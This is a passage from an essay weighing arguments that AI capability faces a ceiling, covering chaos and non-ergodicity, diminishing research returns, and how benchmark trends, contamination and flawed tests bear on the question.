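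Bennett's bound depends on the vocabulary, which better sensors, instruments or computers can enlarge, so the theory gives a separate ceiling for each body rather than one for all of them. Bennett notes that no finite system can reach the highest bound and that too large a vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He therefore suggests that artificial general intelligence will be safer, but more limited, than others have supposed. However, the theory doesn't quantify how far below the bound real systems must stay, so it doesn't show that their limits are low enough to make them safe.

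In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) consider an excess of complexity rather than a shortage of memory. They suggest that AI systems may have critical points, like the temperature at which water boils, beyond which performance levels off or becomes unstable. They simulated hypothetical paths of AI development, using benchmark performance as a proxy for both capability and complexity. In the simulations, systems that passed an upper threshold of complexity began to perform unpredictably.

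The result depends on the assumed threshold, so it shows how development might look if such a threshold existed but doesn't show that one exists. Using a single quantity for capability and complexity is also questionable, because a system can become more capable by becoming simpler, as when a model replaces a million memorised sums with the rule for addition. The hypothesis would gain support if developers found that real systems became less reliable beyond a certain size, and that changes to their training didn't help.

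### Do chaotic worlds reduce the value of intelligence?

Some sceptics argue that further intelligence, even if possible, would achieve less and less because the world is hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about 1,000-fold, which takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely adds only another 20 days. In 1969, Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be even less predictable, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If so, no improvement in measurement would extend a detailed forecast beyond a few weeks.

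Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claiming that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models of complex systems such as brains and societies. Their main reason is that these systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that what happens over time in one history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

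They illustrate the term with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a gain and a loss multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a machine trained on past data from complex systems is not guaranteed to succeed in the future, because new situations will not come from the same distribution.

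A learner can handle the gamble. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win or 0.9 after a loss, for a long-run gain of about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack the regularity of this example. That may be true of many, but the gamble is non-ergodic and still learnable, so non-ergodicity is not enough to make a system unlearnable. They need a separate argument about which systems have no usable regularities.

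The lack of a guarantee applies to people too, since they also learn from the past and live in a changing world. If they can still cope with new situations, such a world must allow some successful learning. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the human organism has abilities no mathematical model can reproduce. But a machine does not need to reproduce the whole brain to succeed at what brains do, as AlphaZero showed in chess.

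Landgrebe and Smith agree with the defenders of neural networks that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. But they object that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, and that it assumes a stable function to approximate. Their case therefore doesn't support the argument from memory.

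They also reject the reply that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle. The simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain this way, but it has less force against systems that learn from data, because they don't depend on such a copy.

The broader claim that chaos makes intelligence less useful faces several objections. Li points out that we can predict how a gas will expand without following its particles, because the large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most of the details. In the same way, anyone can predict that summer will be warmer than winter, even though nobody can forecast the temperature at noon a year from today. An agent can also control a system that it can't forecast. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can keep it upright with frequent small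 corrections, without knowing where it will lean in ten seconds.

Small advantages can also be valuable in competition. A trader whose forecasts are right 51% of the time may do very well against rivals who are right 50% of the time. Many fields, including mathematics and programming, involve little chaos. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect low returns to intelligence in tasks such as long-range weather forecasting, but not to expect them everywhere.

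### Diminishing returns in research

A related argument is that each improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. Genewein and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom and others, who estimated that keeping computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a constant effort would bring slower and slower progress.

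Research effort may not stay steady. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, this growth would allow 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. But they would still have to wait for experiments and compete for computing power. Genewein and colleagues think the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, which seems more likely to hold for theoretical work than for research that depends on slow experiments.

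Diminishing returns are also different from a ceiling. If each unit of progress takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, and computing power grows tenfold a year, progress continues at one unit a year. It stops only if the growth in computing power stops. *Against the singularity hypothesis* examines a much stronger claim, that artificial agents will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until this causes a break in human history. That claim could be false even if intelligence had no ceiling, because growth can be slow and still continue without limit.

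### What capability trends can show

Recent progress in AI has been fast by most measures, including FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. If the scores reflect real ability, any ceiling must be above the level these systems have reached, but the scores don't show how far above.

For example, suppose an ability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, following the usual S-shaped curve. The ceiling is 1,000 units in one case and a million in another.

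| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |

After five years, the first two cases differ by only 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in most measures of AI ability. After ten years, the lower ceiling is obvious, but the higher one still looks the same as having no ceiling. A trend of any length is compatible with a ceiling beyond the data.

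Landgrebe and Smith doubt that benchmark scores measure general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers long used to compare models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its researchers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. They also found signs that several models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith also cite evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published only the best result.

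Memorised solutions inflate a model's scores, while tests that reject correct programs unfairly lower them. Memorisation can't explain correct solutions to problems that nobody had solved before, such as some of the computer-checked proofs from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list. It is therefore reasonable to doubt the exact size of the recent gains, but hard to attribute them all to faulty tests.

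A slowdown would be just as ambiguous, because a saturated test, a shortage of memory and a failed search can all produce a plateau. To learn how near a ceiling is, researchers would have to vary these factors separately, as DeepMind's team did with AdA. If nothing they tried made a difference, a nearby ceiling would become more likely, but they could never rule out that a change nobody had thought of would work.
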